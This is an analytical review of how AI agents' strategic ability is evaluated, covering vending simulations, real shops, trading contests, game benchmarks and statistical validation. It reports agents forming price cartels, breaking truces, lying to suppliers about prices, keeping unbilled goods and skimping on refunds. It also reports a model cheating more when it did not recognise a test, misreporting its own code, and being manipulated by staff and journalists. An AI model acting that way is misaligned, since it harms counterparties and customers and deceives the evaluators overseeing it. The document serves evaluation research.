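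The scores have wide margins of error. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, plus or minus $2,094, so its lead over Claude Opus 4.7, which averaged $10,937, means little. The scores also exclude the cost of running the agent. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports fees of $810 per simulated year for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428. Subtracting these fees reduces GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol from $1,087 to $381.

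Andon Labs reports that the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and to get good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. Steady tool use is mostly bookkeeping and memory, and many solo tasks would test it just as well. Getting good prices includes bargaining with someone who wants a higher price. Claude Fable 5.2, which came 12th with $9,628, had trouble with both. 新智元 reports that it placed orders too small for wholesale prices, paid 40% more for the same goods and forgot things.

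A single bank balance can't show how much each weakness cost. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark in which agents run vending machines at several sites, likewise argues that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. It describes other 2026 benchmarks that give more detail, including Business Arena, which traces gains and losses to particular actions, and E-Commerce Bench, which scores separate parts of running up to four online stores. A simpler check would be to run Vending-Bench 2 twice, once unchanged and once with every supplier's prices fixed and fair. The second score would mostly measure bookkeeping, stocking and pricing, and the change in a model's rank between the two runs would show how much its bargaining mattered.

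### Competitors at the same location

An agent in Vending-Bench 2 has no real opponents except its suppliers. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can start price wars, trade with each other or cooperate, but each gets its own score. In September 2026, Andon Labs ran three new models alone and then against each other in four Arena games.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Drop |
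| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | 27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | 12% |

GPT-6 Sol, which earned the most alone, also earned the most against rivals, winning three of the four games. This would be expected if both tests mainly measured competent management. The drop from solo to Arena score may be a better indicator of strategy than the Arena score itself, because it roughly measures how much competition reduced each model's earnings. Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest drop, but it had also earned the least alone, and four games are too few to tell whether it is better at handling rivals.

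Some of the agents' behaviour was clearly strategic. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale goods and then dictate that competitor's prices. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 also broke 11 truces, while a GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one. Persuading a rival to keep prices high and then undercutting it requires alliance-building and a sense of timing.

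A model's disposition also affects these scores. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, and it also earned less than its predecessor. Its refusals to collude don't explain the lower earnings, which came in solo runs where it had no rivals to collude with. GPT-6 Astra never lied to suppliers, as far as Andon Labs could tell, and still earned more than every Claude model. So misconduct isn't necessary for a high score, at least in the solo version.

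### Simulated markets

Other simulations put more agents into the same market. In Zheng, Duan and colleagues' *Market-Bench*, language models play retailers who bid for limited stock in auctions, then set prices and write advertising slogans. A buyer notices a retailer only if its slogan is close in meaning to the buyer's hidden profile. This rewards working out what customers want, but a slogan that scores well on a computer's measure of similarity might not persuade a person. *Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) combines auctions, bluffing and bargaining in one game of 50 to 60 turns. At that length, overspending early can hurt a player later, and bookkeeping is less likely to decide the result.

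In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, released in 2025, some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. They search, exchange messages and make deals. Leading models of the time came close to the best possible outcome for customers when the search results were ideal, but did much worse as the market grew. They also strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. A seller can therefore look like a skilled negotiator just because it replies quickly, so the environment is more useful for finding weaknesses in shopping agents than for ranking sellers by strategic skill.

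### Civilization

In the Civilization series of computer games, players spend hundreds of turns founding cities, developing technology, negotiating and fighting. Building libraries instead of soldiers may give a player an advantage a hundred turns later, or leave a city defenceless when a neighbour attacks. Few games require as much long-term planning against rivals. Civilization also involves an unusual amount of routine work, since a player may have to move dozens of units every turn.

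CivRealm, a 2024 test environment based on a free version of the game, left all of this to the agents. Neither language models nor programs trained by trial and error made much progress in the full game. That result can't show whether the language models planned badly or couldn't handle the controls.

Vox Deorum, a 2025 system for Civilization V, has a language model set the overall strategy while the game's ordinary software moves the units. This removes most of the bookkeeping from the score. Over 2,327 complete games, two open models played about as well as the software alone, but in noticeably different styles. The software could make up for a poor strategy, so the important comparison is with the same software following a randomly chosen strategy. The built-in opponent is also a modest standard, because results against it don't show how a model would fare against a good human player.

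### Programs that compete

In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), language models write programs that compete on their behalf. In each of 15 rounds, two models have up to 30 turns to edit their code, and then the programs play each other at one of six games, such as poker or a tank battle. Each model receives the records of earlier rounds but not its opponent's code. It keeps no memory of earlier rounds except what it has written into its own files.

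Eight models, all from 2025, played 1,680 tournaments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with an Elo rating of 1,389, followed by GPT-5 with 1,360, and Qwen3 Coder came last with 952. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was only fourth at poker, where GPT-5 led by 170 points.

The models had little trouble operating the tools. More than 85% of their commands worked, and after a failed command the next one succeeded more than 80% of the time. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which won 71% of rounds overall, won less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models can't rethink a failing strategy.

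The low figure could also arise without any such weakness. Suppose a model wins 95% of rounds in 70% of its pairings, and 15% of rounds in the other 30%. It wins 71% of rounds overall. Most of its losses come in the hard pairings, so after a loss it wins the next round only 25% of the time, even though no round affects another. To measure adaptation, evaluators would have to compare the model's win rate after a loss with its win rate in other rounds of the same game against the same opponent.

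The models' working records are better evidence. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to read them and checked a sample by hand. For every model except the two Claude models, neither the records of past rounds nor any test justified the changes in more than 65% of rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 tested their changes in only about one round in five.

Even good information about an opponent didn't help much. When Yang and colleagues let three models read each other's code from the previous round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read it in 99% of rounds and won slightly less often than before. GPT-5 read it in 13% of rounds and won more often. The ratings therefore seem to reflect code quality more than insight into a particular opponent.

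The paper also compares models with human programmers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to win a single round against an expert's program. Four models also climbed ladders of programs written by people, 58 for a robot game and 264 for Core War, in which programs try to disable each other in a shared memory. The paper names GPT-5 mini as the best climber, at rank 57 in the robot game and rank 260 in Core War. But the figures make more sense if rank 1 is the strongest program, because the paper also describes a substantial gap between models and experts, and GPT-5 mini had the lowest Core War rating of the four. In that case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got furthest in the robot game (rank 43) and GPT-5 in Core War (rank 201), and each passed roughly the weakest quarter of the human entries. Models have improved so much at programming since 2025 that the gap may have closed.

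### Exploiting gaps in the simulator

Every simulator leaves things out, and an agent can profit from what is missing. Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games. A real firm that refunded so little would face disputed card payments and bad reviews, and one that fixed prices might face prosecution. If the simulation leaves out these consequences, part of the agent's profit comes from the omission. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for. A real firm might also get away with this for a while, but is unlikely to do so with the same supplier all year.

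Some dirty tricks don't rely on gaps in the simulation. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 per soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price. Human suppliers sometimes fall for this too. Collusion is harder to classify, because it takes skill at cooperation but the profit from it overstates what a firm could safely earn. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, which simulated auctions with three buyers and three sellers, every model tested used private messages to agree on prices.

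Designers find such behaviour mainly by reading what the agents wrote and did. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure at the time or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. To measure how much a gap in the simulation inflates scores, designers could close the gap, for example by adding customers who dispute unpaid refunds and an authority that fines cartels, and run the same models again. If a model's profit then collapsed, much of its original score came from the gap.

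Another method is to plant a shortcut in a task and record which models take it. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at one such task, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated about as often in both cases (57% and 53%). The work took only a few days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a model that doesn't cheat may have recognised the test. A model's own reports also need checking, since Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes misstated which numbers its code used.

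Recognising a test can also lower a score. During its simulated year running the vending machine, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled from the original paper that each product had a reference price and a set sensitivity to price changes. This contamination should have helped it. But the model also treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customers' complaints as possible test questions, and it avoided risks. Andon Labs thinks this caution only partly explains the poor result.

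Andon Labs is trying to make its simulations harder to recognise by building them from real businesses. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* describes "digital clones", which copy the state of a real site, such as a café, into a simulation that several models can continue from the same point. The copied records show how customers reacted to the café's real prices, but once an agent charges a different price, the software has to invent their reaction.

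## Agents in real markets, and why open adversarial tests are rare

Since 2025, several groups have let agents run a real shop, trade people's belongings and invest real money. These studies don't need to simulate the other side's reactions, but they are hard to repeat, so it is often unclear how much of a result is due to luck.

### A shop run by Claude

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers. The shop lost money. Claudius passed up a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, saying only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and employees talked it into discounts. One employee questioned the point of a staff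 discount when nearly all the customers worked at Anthropic. Claudius then announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius had real customers in the first phase, but Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling it. The phase therefore shows little about how the agent would deal with real suppliers.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks with a loss became rare. But Anthropic also rewrote the instructions, added a customer database, showed Claudius what each item had cost and appointed a second agent as its manager. It didn't keep the old setup in any shop for comparison, so we can't tell from the profits how much the better models contributed. According to Anthropic, it also helped that staff had begun to tire of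 pressing Claudius for deals.

Staff who kept trying could still fool Claudius. During a vote on a name for the manager agent, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had backed a colleague's suggestion. Claudius accepted the claim and then announced that the colleague, Mihir, was now the chief executive. The people running the project had to take back control.

Outsiders have also tested such agents. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* tried the setups from both phases and found ways to get free goods. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tried a newer agent called Vendo. It rejected a forged letter that claimed official approval for a request, but it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. The two newsrooms used different tricks, so we can't tell whether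 Vendo was harder to fool than Claudius. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told *Fortune* that humans probably couldn't run the original vending machine much better, but nobody has reported testing this by putting a person in charge of the same machine.

### Trading people's belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had better controls. For one week in December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. The agents then posted offers and haggled without consulting them. Each person had $100 to spend. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then handed over the actual goods, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

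Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and carried out the deals from only one run. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
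| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so the stronger model was worth 12% to 13% per deal. This is good evidence that model quality affects bargaining, because models were assigned at random and the same people and goods appeared in every run. The price estimates are less reliable than the count of deals because they include only items that sold, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may be too high if Opus was better at finding promising partners. No goods changed hands in the runs that included Haiku, but participants didn't know at the time which run was real.

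People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. But the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so many people may have noticed even though the survey did not show a significant difference. They rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair (4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides).

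Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Colleagues selling each other items such as ping-pong balls have little reason to cheat. A stronger model's advantage could be larger or smaller among strangers who have a reason to cheat.

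### Trading with real money

Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1, gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* presents it as a test of whether a model can trade systematically with minimal guidance. The first season lasted just over two weeks and ended on 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. The other four, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and GPT-5, finished with between $4,126 and $5,799.

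Luck could explain a ranking like this. If six equally good models traded for 17 days and luck moved each account by about 5% a day, lucky and unlucky days would partly cancel out, and luck would move an account by about 5% × √17, or 21%, over the whole period. The best and worst accounts would finish about 53 percentage points apart on average. The gap in Alpha Arena was 81 points, which equally good models would produce with daily swings of about 8%.

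A model's trading habits can also look like skill over a short period. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that GPT-5, Grok and Gemini bet on falling prices more often than the other models did. All three lost heavily, but the same habit might have made money in a fortnight when prices fell.

A longer contest had the same problem. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a prediction market, for 57 days from 12 January 2026. All six lost money. The last column is calculated from the account values.

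| Model | Whole period | To 14 February | From 15 February |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | −7.2% | −9.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | −20.0% | −4.4% | −16.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | −11.9% | −9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | −7.2% | −20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | −25.3% | −7.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | −26.8% | −5.4% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the spread to systematic differences between the models rather than luck. But the models' order almost reversed between the first part and the second, with a rank correlation of −0.81, whereas systematic differences should have led the same models to do well in both. The two models at the bottom of the final table lost the least after 14 February, though this may be because they were trading less by then.

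The same models lost 1.1% on average on Polymarket, where they could choose their own markets. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks, but that figure is close to the Kalshi loss for all 57 days. From mid-February, the Kalshi accounts lost about 11%. One of the six models made no trades on Polymarket, so its return counts as zero.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study with real money. For 21 days in early 2026, 3,505 agents traded their owners' cryptocurrency in a market of 12 memecoins, tokens that people buy mainly to speculate. Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, partly because every trade cost 2.3% in fees. The agents often did the same thing at the same time, so the sample provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. In one hour,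 1,544 of them bought the same token. All the agents ran on one model, so the results can't be used to compare models.

Barton and colleagues measured luck directly in a later fleet of agents, which mostly traded pretend money at live prices. They ran identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart. In one pair, one agent lost $88 and the other gained $21, and in another pair, one gained $9 and the other lost $75. They also gave three leading models the same 416 recorded trading situations and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions.

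### What an open-ended adversarial environment is

An environment is open-ended and adversarial if nobody has listed the possible actions in advance, opponents adapt, and participants can contest the rules and care about the results. A campaign against a rent increase has all these features. Tenants, who may lose their homes, can go to the newspapers or withhold rent, and the landlord can offer some of them a private deal. Both sides can lobby the council to change the law on rents.

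| Study | Unlisted actions | Adapting opponents | Contestable rules | Results that matter to participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Vend | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Hardly |
| Project Deal | Mostly | A little | No | A little |
| Alpha Arena | No | A little | No | Only to the funder |
| Prediction Arena | No | Hardly | No | Only to the funder |
| Memecoin market | No | Partly | No | Yes |

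Project Vend comes closest to an open adversarial test in a real market. Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, could offer customers almost anything. Anthropic staff kept inventing new ways to trick it, and one employee disputed who was in charge. But the staff were playing for fun, and Anthropic covered the losses.

The trading contests have higher stakes, but agents can do little in them except buy, sell or wait. In Prediction Arena, the agents' bets were too small to move prices much, so other traders had little reason to respond to them. Depending on the model, 71% to 97% of settled bets were also on the weather, which traders can't influence. The memecoin agents did influence one another, but they couldn't negotiate or change the rules.

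### Why no standard test meets the definition

Real-world tests produce little evidence for the money they cost. In the first season of Alpha Arena, the models together lost about $17,700 of their $60,000, and the season produced one result per model. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) points out that every exploratory move on a live prediction market uses up real money, which rules out large-scale training. Researchers also can't replay a real market or crisis from the same starting point.

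A standard test also needs similar conditions for every model, but human opponents change. They learn which tricks work, tell others about them and eventually get bored, as Anthropic's staff did. A model tested in March therefore faces a different test from one tested in the same shop in September.

The risk to bystanders limits what evaluators can try. An Andon Labs agent called Luna hired two full-time workers for a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, so that their livelihoods don't depend on an AI's judgment. Evaluators could hardly give the same protection to everyone affected by a failed trade negotiation or a border dispute.

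People can also disagree about who won, even in a small shop. Claudius's manager agent cut the number of discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which forgo all the revenue from a sale, so whether it was strict depends on the measure. Disagreements about who won are more fundamental in diplomacy, where much of the evidence is secret.

### The case of foreign policy

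In a July 2026 review, Pozniak and Sania group the difficulties of testing AI in foreign policy under representation, inference and specification. Representation is difficult because foreign policy has no fixed list of moves, unlike a multiple-choice test. Inference is the problem of establishing what is true. Governments hide what they want and mislead each other, so they are trying to conceal the facts an evaluator would need for an answer key. Specification is the problem of defining success, which they describe as partly a political act. Different judges will give different scores to a ceasefire that saves lives this year but leaves a dictator in power.

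They screened 79,954 records, mostly titles and abstracts of research published between 2018 and April 2026, and found 12 relevant papers. Seven use stand-ins such as Diplomacy and Civilization. They class the other five as direct evaluations of real-world statecraft, which is generous because two of them are the simulations by Rivera and colleagues and by Lamparth and colleagues.

The count is probably too low. Pozniak and Sania cite an earlier benchmark of foreign-policy decisions by Jensen and colleagues that isn't among their five direct evaluations. They also found no relevant papers in a check of 500 records that their keyword search had excluded. But even if those 500 were a random sample, up to about 0.6% of the excluded records could still be relevant, or more than 400 papers. The true number is surely far lower, but the check doesn't establish that it is close to 12. Pozniak and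 Sania also acknowledge that a search of public research can't find tests that governments keep secret. Their broader point that public tests are scarce is still plausible, since even a few dozen papers would be very few for such an important use of AI.

One proposal is to test models on bounded sub-tasks instead of scoring foreign policy as a whole. A model could map what each government wants, spot signs of escalation, suggest options, check a draft treaty for ambiguous clauses or monitor whether the parties comply. An accountable person would take over between these steps and combine the results. Evaluators would compare people working alone, the model working alone and the two together.

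This is a sensible way to decide whether a foreign ministry should use a model to check treaties. But good scores on the parts don't guarantee a good strategy. *Beyond Forecasting* describes research in which leading models' probabilities were as accurate as a prediction market's, yet their trades lost money. This may be partly because a trader who is only as accurate as the market still has to pay trading costs. Barton and colleagues provide a clearer example, in which someone who graded only what the agents bought would have missed a weakness in when they sold. When the researchers recalculated the trades with the same purchases but an automatic rule for when to sell, the average result improved by 0.39% of the position.

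Opponents make the problem worse because they can look for the model's weakest sub-task. Suppose a model scores 95% on four of the sub-tasks and 50% on checking drafts. Its average is 86%, but a rival government that discovers the weakness will hide its demands in the drafts, where the model catches only half of them.

Pozniak and Sania would leave combining the parts to a person, and they consider it somewhat irrelevant whether a model is "good" at foreign policy overall. That makes sense for supervised use, but their tests would not measure the ability to turn an understanding of the other side into a plan that still works after that side responds. This ability is a large part of strategic capability. Breaking the work into parts is still useful for finding out why an agent failed, as the selling rule example shows. A full evaluation would need scores for the parts and for the whole.

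### Designs that could fill the gap

Evaluators could pay consenting people to beat an agent. For example, 60 volunteers could each bargain with a shop agent for up to €50 worth of goods and keep whatever they got. Each would face one of two models, chosen at random. They could lie, team up or pretend to be the manager, but not break the law or involve outsiders. The evaluators could lose at most €3,000. These safeguards make the test less realistic, because few people will spend weeks planning a fraud for €50, and people who have agreed to a game may lie more freely than they would in a real shop.

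Repeated seasons would show whether agents improve, if one old agent takes part unchanged each time. Suppose the old agent loses €300 in the first season and €500 in the second, because the volunteers have become better at exploiting it. A new agent that loses €350 in the second season has done €150 better than the old one, even though it lost €50 more than the old one did in the first season. The *Wall Street Journal* test was a step in this direction, since the same newsroom tried both of Claudius's setups. However, returning volunteers would learn the old agent's particular weaknesses. Recruiting new volunteers each season would avoid this, but they would never become as skilled as experienced opponents.

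Alpha Arena already runs in seasons. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* reports that a new season began with $320,000 and several competitions. Trading contests could also include identical copies of each model and a program that trades at random, to show how large a gap luck can produce. But copies that trade on the same days face the same market conditions, so the contest would still need to run for many days. If luck moves an account by 5% a day, a true advantage of 0.2% a day would take about 2,500 days, or nearly seven years, to become statistically significant.

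No trading contest lets participants try to change the rules, but a marketplace like Project Deal could. Participants and their agents could propose new fees or voting rights and campaign for them, within limits that the organisers set. An agent could then win by changing the market instead of by haggling well. Groups that voted for different rules would be taking different tests, so the organisers could no longer compare their results.

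For diplomacy and defence, Pozniak and Sania suggest letting vetted experts run sensitive tests in secure settings. This could give evaluators realistic material, but outsiders couldn't check the results. A ministry could also have an agent follow a real negotiation and recommend moves without making them, much as Petersson advises companies to let an AI run a shadow copy of their business. This would put nobody outside the ministry at risk, but the other government would be responding to the human diplomats' moves, so the test wouldn't show how it would respond to the agent's.

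## How to check whether the different measures agree

Game tournaments, negotiations, forecasts and real purchases might measure one strategic ability, several separate ones, or mostly general capability. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a way to investigate the same problem with personality tests. Researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and put the correlations between all the scores into one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

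Evaluators need several methods because every score depends partly on the method used to obtain it. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske cite, schoolchildren rated their classmates. Their ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test. The high correlation may have arisen because the raters gave high marks for everything to the children they liked, rather than because polite children are honest.

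### Two traits and two methods

The two traits in this example are negotiation and forecasting opponents' moves. Researchers measure both in a game between models and in an exercise with people, which gives four scores per model and six correlations between pairs of scores. All the values are invented.

| Scores compared | What they share | Two real traits | Only a method effect | One general ability |
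| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negotiation in the game and with people | Trait | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Forecasting in the game and with people | Trait | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Negotiation and forecasting, both in the game | Method | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Negotiation and forecasting, both with people | Method | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Negotiation in the game, forecasting with people | Neither | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
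| Forecasting in the game, negotiation with people | Neither | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Campbell and Fiske expect scores for the same trait from different methods to correlate clearly above zero, and more strongly than scores that share only a method or nothing. The numbers for two real traits meet these conditions. With three or more traits, the correlations between traits should also follow the same pattern for every method.

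In the "method effect" column, models that negotiate well in the game also forecast well in it, but neither score predicts much about how they do with people. The game scores might reflect how well a model handles the software. A researcher who had run only the game might conclude from the 0.70 correlation that both scores measure a strategic trait.

When all six correlations are about 0.6, the scores agree across methods but don't distinguish the two traits. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of social intelligence that had this problem. Its three parts (remembering names and faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states) correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31 and with the parts of an ordinary intelligence test at 0.29 to 0.48, so the data gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate trait. Tests of strategic capability could likewise fail to distinguish it from other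 abilities.

The measures should share as little of their method as possible, including the judge. Desai and colleagues sorted benchmarks into just two groups, those graded by a model and all others. Being in the same group strongly predicted that two benchmarks would rank models alike (0.526), while measuring the same concept did not (−0.058). They also found that a benchmark's scores for gender bias agreed more with its own scores for racial bias than with another benchmark's scores for gender bias.

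Shadarevian and colleagues found a partial correlation of 0.90 between their card games and six other games, but this result has the same weakness. Models played against models on the same software in all of these games, so the correlation would belong in the rows for a shared method in the table above.

### Correcting for unreliable scores

Luck lowers correlations. If a negotiation test gives a model a noticeably different score each time, that score can't correlate strongly with anything, even if the underlying skill does. A test's reliability is the correlation to expect between two separate runs of it on the same models. Dividing by the reliabilities of both tests estimates the correlation between error-free scores:

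corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y).

With an observed correlation of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, this gives 0.5 / √0.42, or about 0.77.

Correcting for unreliability can strengthen or weaken the case for a separate trait. If the correlation of 0.5 is between two negotiation tests, they agree better than they seemed to. If it is between a negotiation test and a mathematics exam, the negotiation test is less distinctive than it looked. An unreliable test tends to look as if it measures something new, because its random errors lower its correlations with all other tests.

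In the study of schoolchildren, the courtesy score from the word-association test had a reliability of only 0.28, compared with 0.82 for the classmates' ratings. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between the two courtesy measures from 0.13 to 0.27. It also raises the correlation between rated courtesy and rated honesty from 0.74 to 0.91, so the method effect remains.

The formula doesn't reduce uncertainty. With 12 models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.83. Dividing both ends by √0.42 gives −0.16 to 1.29, and the upper end is above 1, the maximum possible correlation. Making the test more reliable is better. By the formula for the reliability of a panel of judges, running six times as many negotiations would raise a reliability of 0.6 to 0.9.

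### How many models it takes

More negotiations per model make each score more precise, but they don't add models. To get an interval for a correlation r across n models, statisticians convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert back. With 12 models and a correlation of 0.6, z is 0.69 and the margin is 0.65, so the interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.87. The two tests might agree almost perfectly or hardly at all. With 50 models, it would run from 0.39 to 0.75.

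Models from one family share training data and methods, so they provide less information than unrelated models. In the extreme case where the 12 models came from four families, each with identical members, there would be only four observations, and the interval would run from −0.85 to 0.99. Desai and colleagues, whose 53 models came from 31 families, accounted for this by repeatedly drawing families at random, recalculating the correlations each time and using the spread of the results as the interval.

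The matrix requires more models than a single correlation does, because its conclusions depend on differences between correlations. In the example with two real traits, researchers would need about 90 unrelated models to have an 80% chance of showing that the correlation of 0.65 is really higher than the correlation of 0.35. Few if any published tests of strategy include that many.

### What published correlations show

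*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tested forecasting in Freeciv, a free game modelled on Civilization. Models read a report on the game world at turn 60 and answered questions such as whether a civilisation would have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The models' ranking on this test correlated at 0.43 with their ranking on ForecastBench's dataset questions, which are about the real world. It correlated at 0.48 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. ForecastBench correlated more strongly with that index, at 0.68.

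The two forecasting tests therefore agreed with each other less than either did with the index of general capability. With that index held fixed, the partial correlation between them is only about 0.16, a rough estimate because the three correlations come from different sets of models. Agreement was also weaker for more distant events. The game's ranking correlated with ForecastBench at 0.63 for events 30 turns ahead and at 0.17 for events 150 turns ahead.

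*CivWorldBench* (2026), which also uses Freeciv, reports correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 with real-world forecasting leaderboards, each based on only four to six models. With four models, even a correlation of 0.95 has a 95% confidence interval of −0.13 to 1.00. The benchmark's score also correlates slightly less with the leaderboards (0.73 when pooled) than with an index of general capability (0.76), which weakens the paper's conclusion that the score measures forecasting ability beyond general capability.

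The same paper compared forecasting with the quality of advice by having four models in turn advise an agent playing the game. Kimi K3 was the best at predicting trends, but the agent scored 0.66 points lower with Kimi K3's advice than when it reviewed its own plans. GPT-5.6 Sol was third at predicting trends, and its advice helped most, raising the agent's score by 1.40 points. Four advisers are too few for a general conclusion, but among these four, skill at predicting trends was clearly a poor guide to the quality of advice.

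Even the scoring rule can change the result. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models for yes-or-no forecasts and for ranges of likely values for quantities such as the size of a treasury. More capable models did better on the yes-or-no questions (a correlation of 0.45 across 27 models) but worse on the ranges for the most distant turn (−0.42 across 28 models, interval −0.72 to −0.02). The more capable models tended to extrapolate growth too strongly, so the top of their range was far too high when a civilisation collapsed. A researcher who chose the scoring rule after seeing the data could therefore report either a positive or a negative correlation. The difference in sign remained when Merrill and colleagues left out one developer at a time or kept only one model per line of releases.

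For negotiation, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) combined price reductions and profits into one score. This score correlated at 0.93 with MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, at 0.87 with a mathematics test and at 0.80 with a science test. A related analysis in the paper covers six models, and if these correlations also cover only six, that is too few for the differences between them to be meaningful. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) also found that models with better exam results tended to get better prices.

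The table adds two earlier results that compare negotiation with other games. Its intervals treat the models as unrelated, so they are too narrow.

| Measures compared | Correlation | Models | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ForecastBench and general capability | 0.68 | 23 | 0.37 to 0.85 |
| Forecasts in Freeciv and ForecastBench | 0.43 | 30 | 0.08 to 0.68 |
| Forecasts in Freeciv and general capability | 0.48 | 31 | 0.15 to 0.71 |
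| Negotiation score and MMLU | 0.93 | Probably 6 | 0.48 to 0.99 |
| Bargaining and chess in Game Arena | 0.62 | 39 | 0.38 to 0.78 |
| Earnings in *GENSTRAT*'s negotiation and card-game ranking | 0.82 | 10 | 0.39 to 0.96 |

No published study seems to have correlated scores on a strategic test with results in real use across many models. Project Deal, the marketplace among Anthropic's staff, had good controls but compared only two models. Even a correlation might not settle a buyer's decision. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) defines a benchmark as complete for a decision only if the same decision is right for all systems with the same results on it. A bargaining benchmark fails this condition if two agents score equally on it but only one reveals its owner's price limit to anyone who asks.

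### A validation study from start to finish

A study could test whether strategic scores predict how much models save on real purchases, beyond what general capability predicts. The researchers would publish their tests, scoring rules and planned analysis before collecting data.

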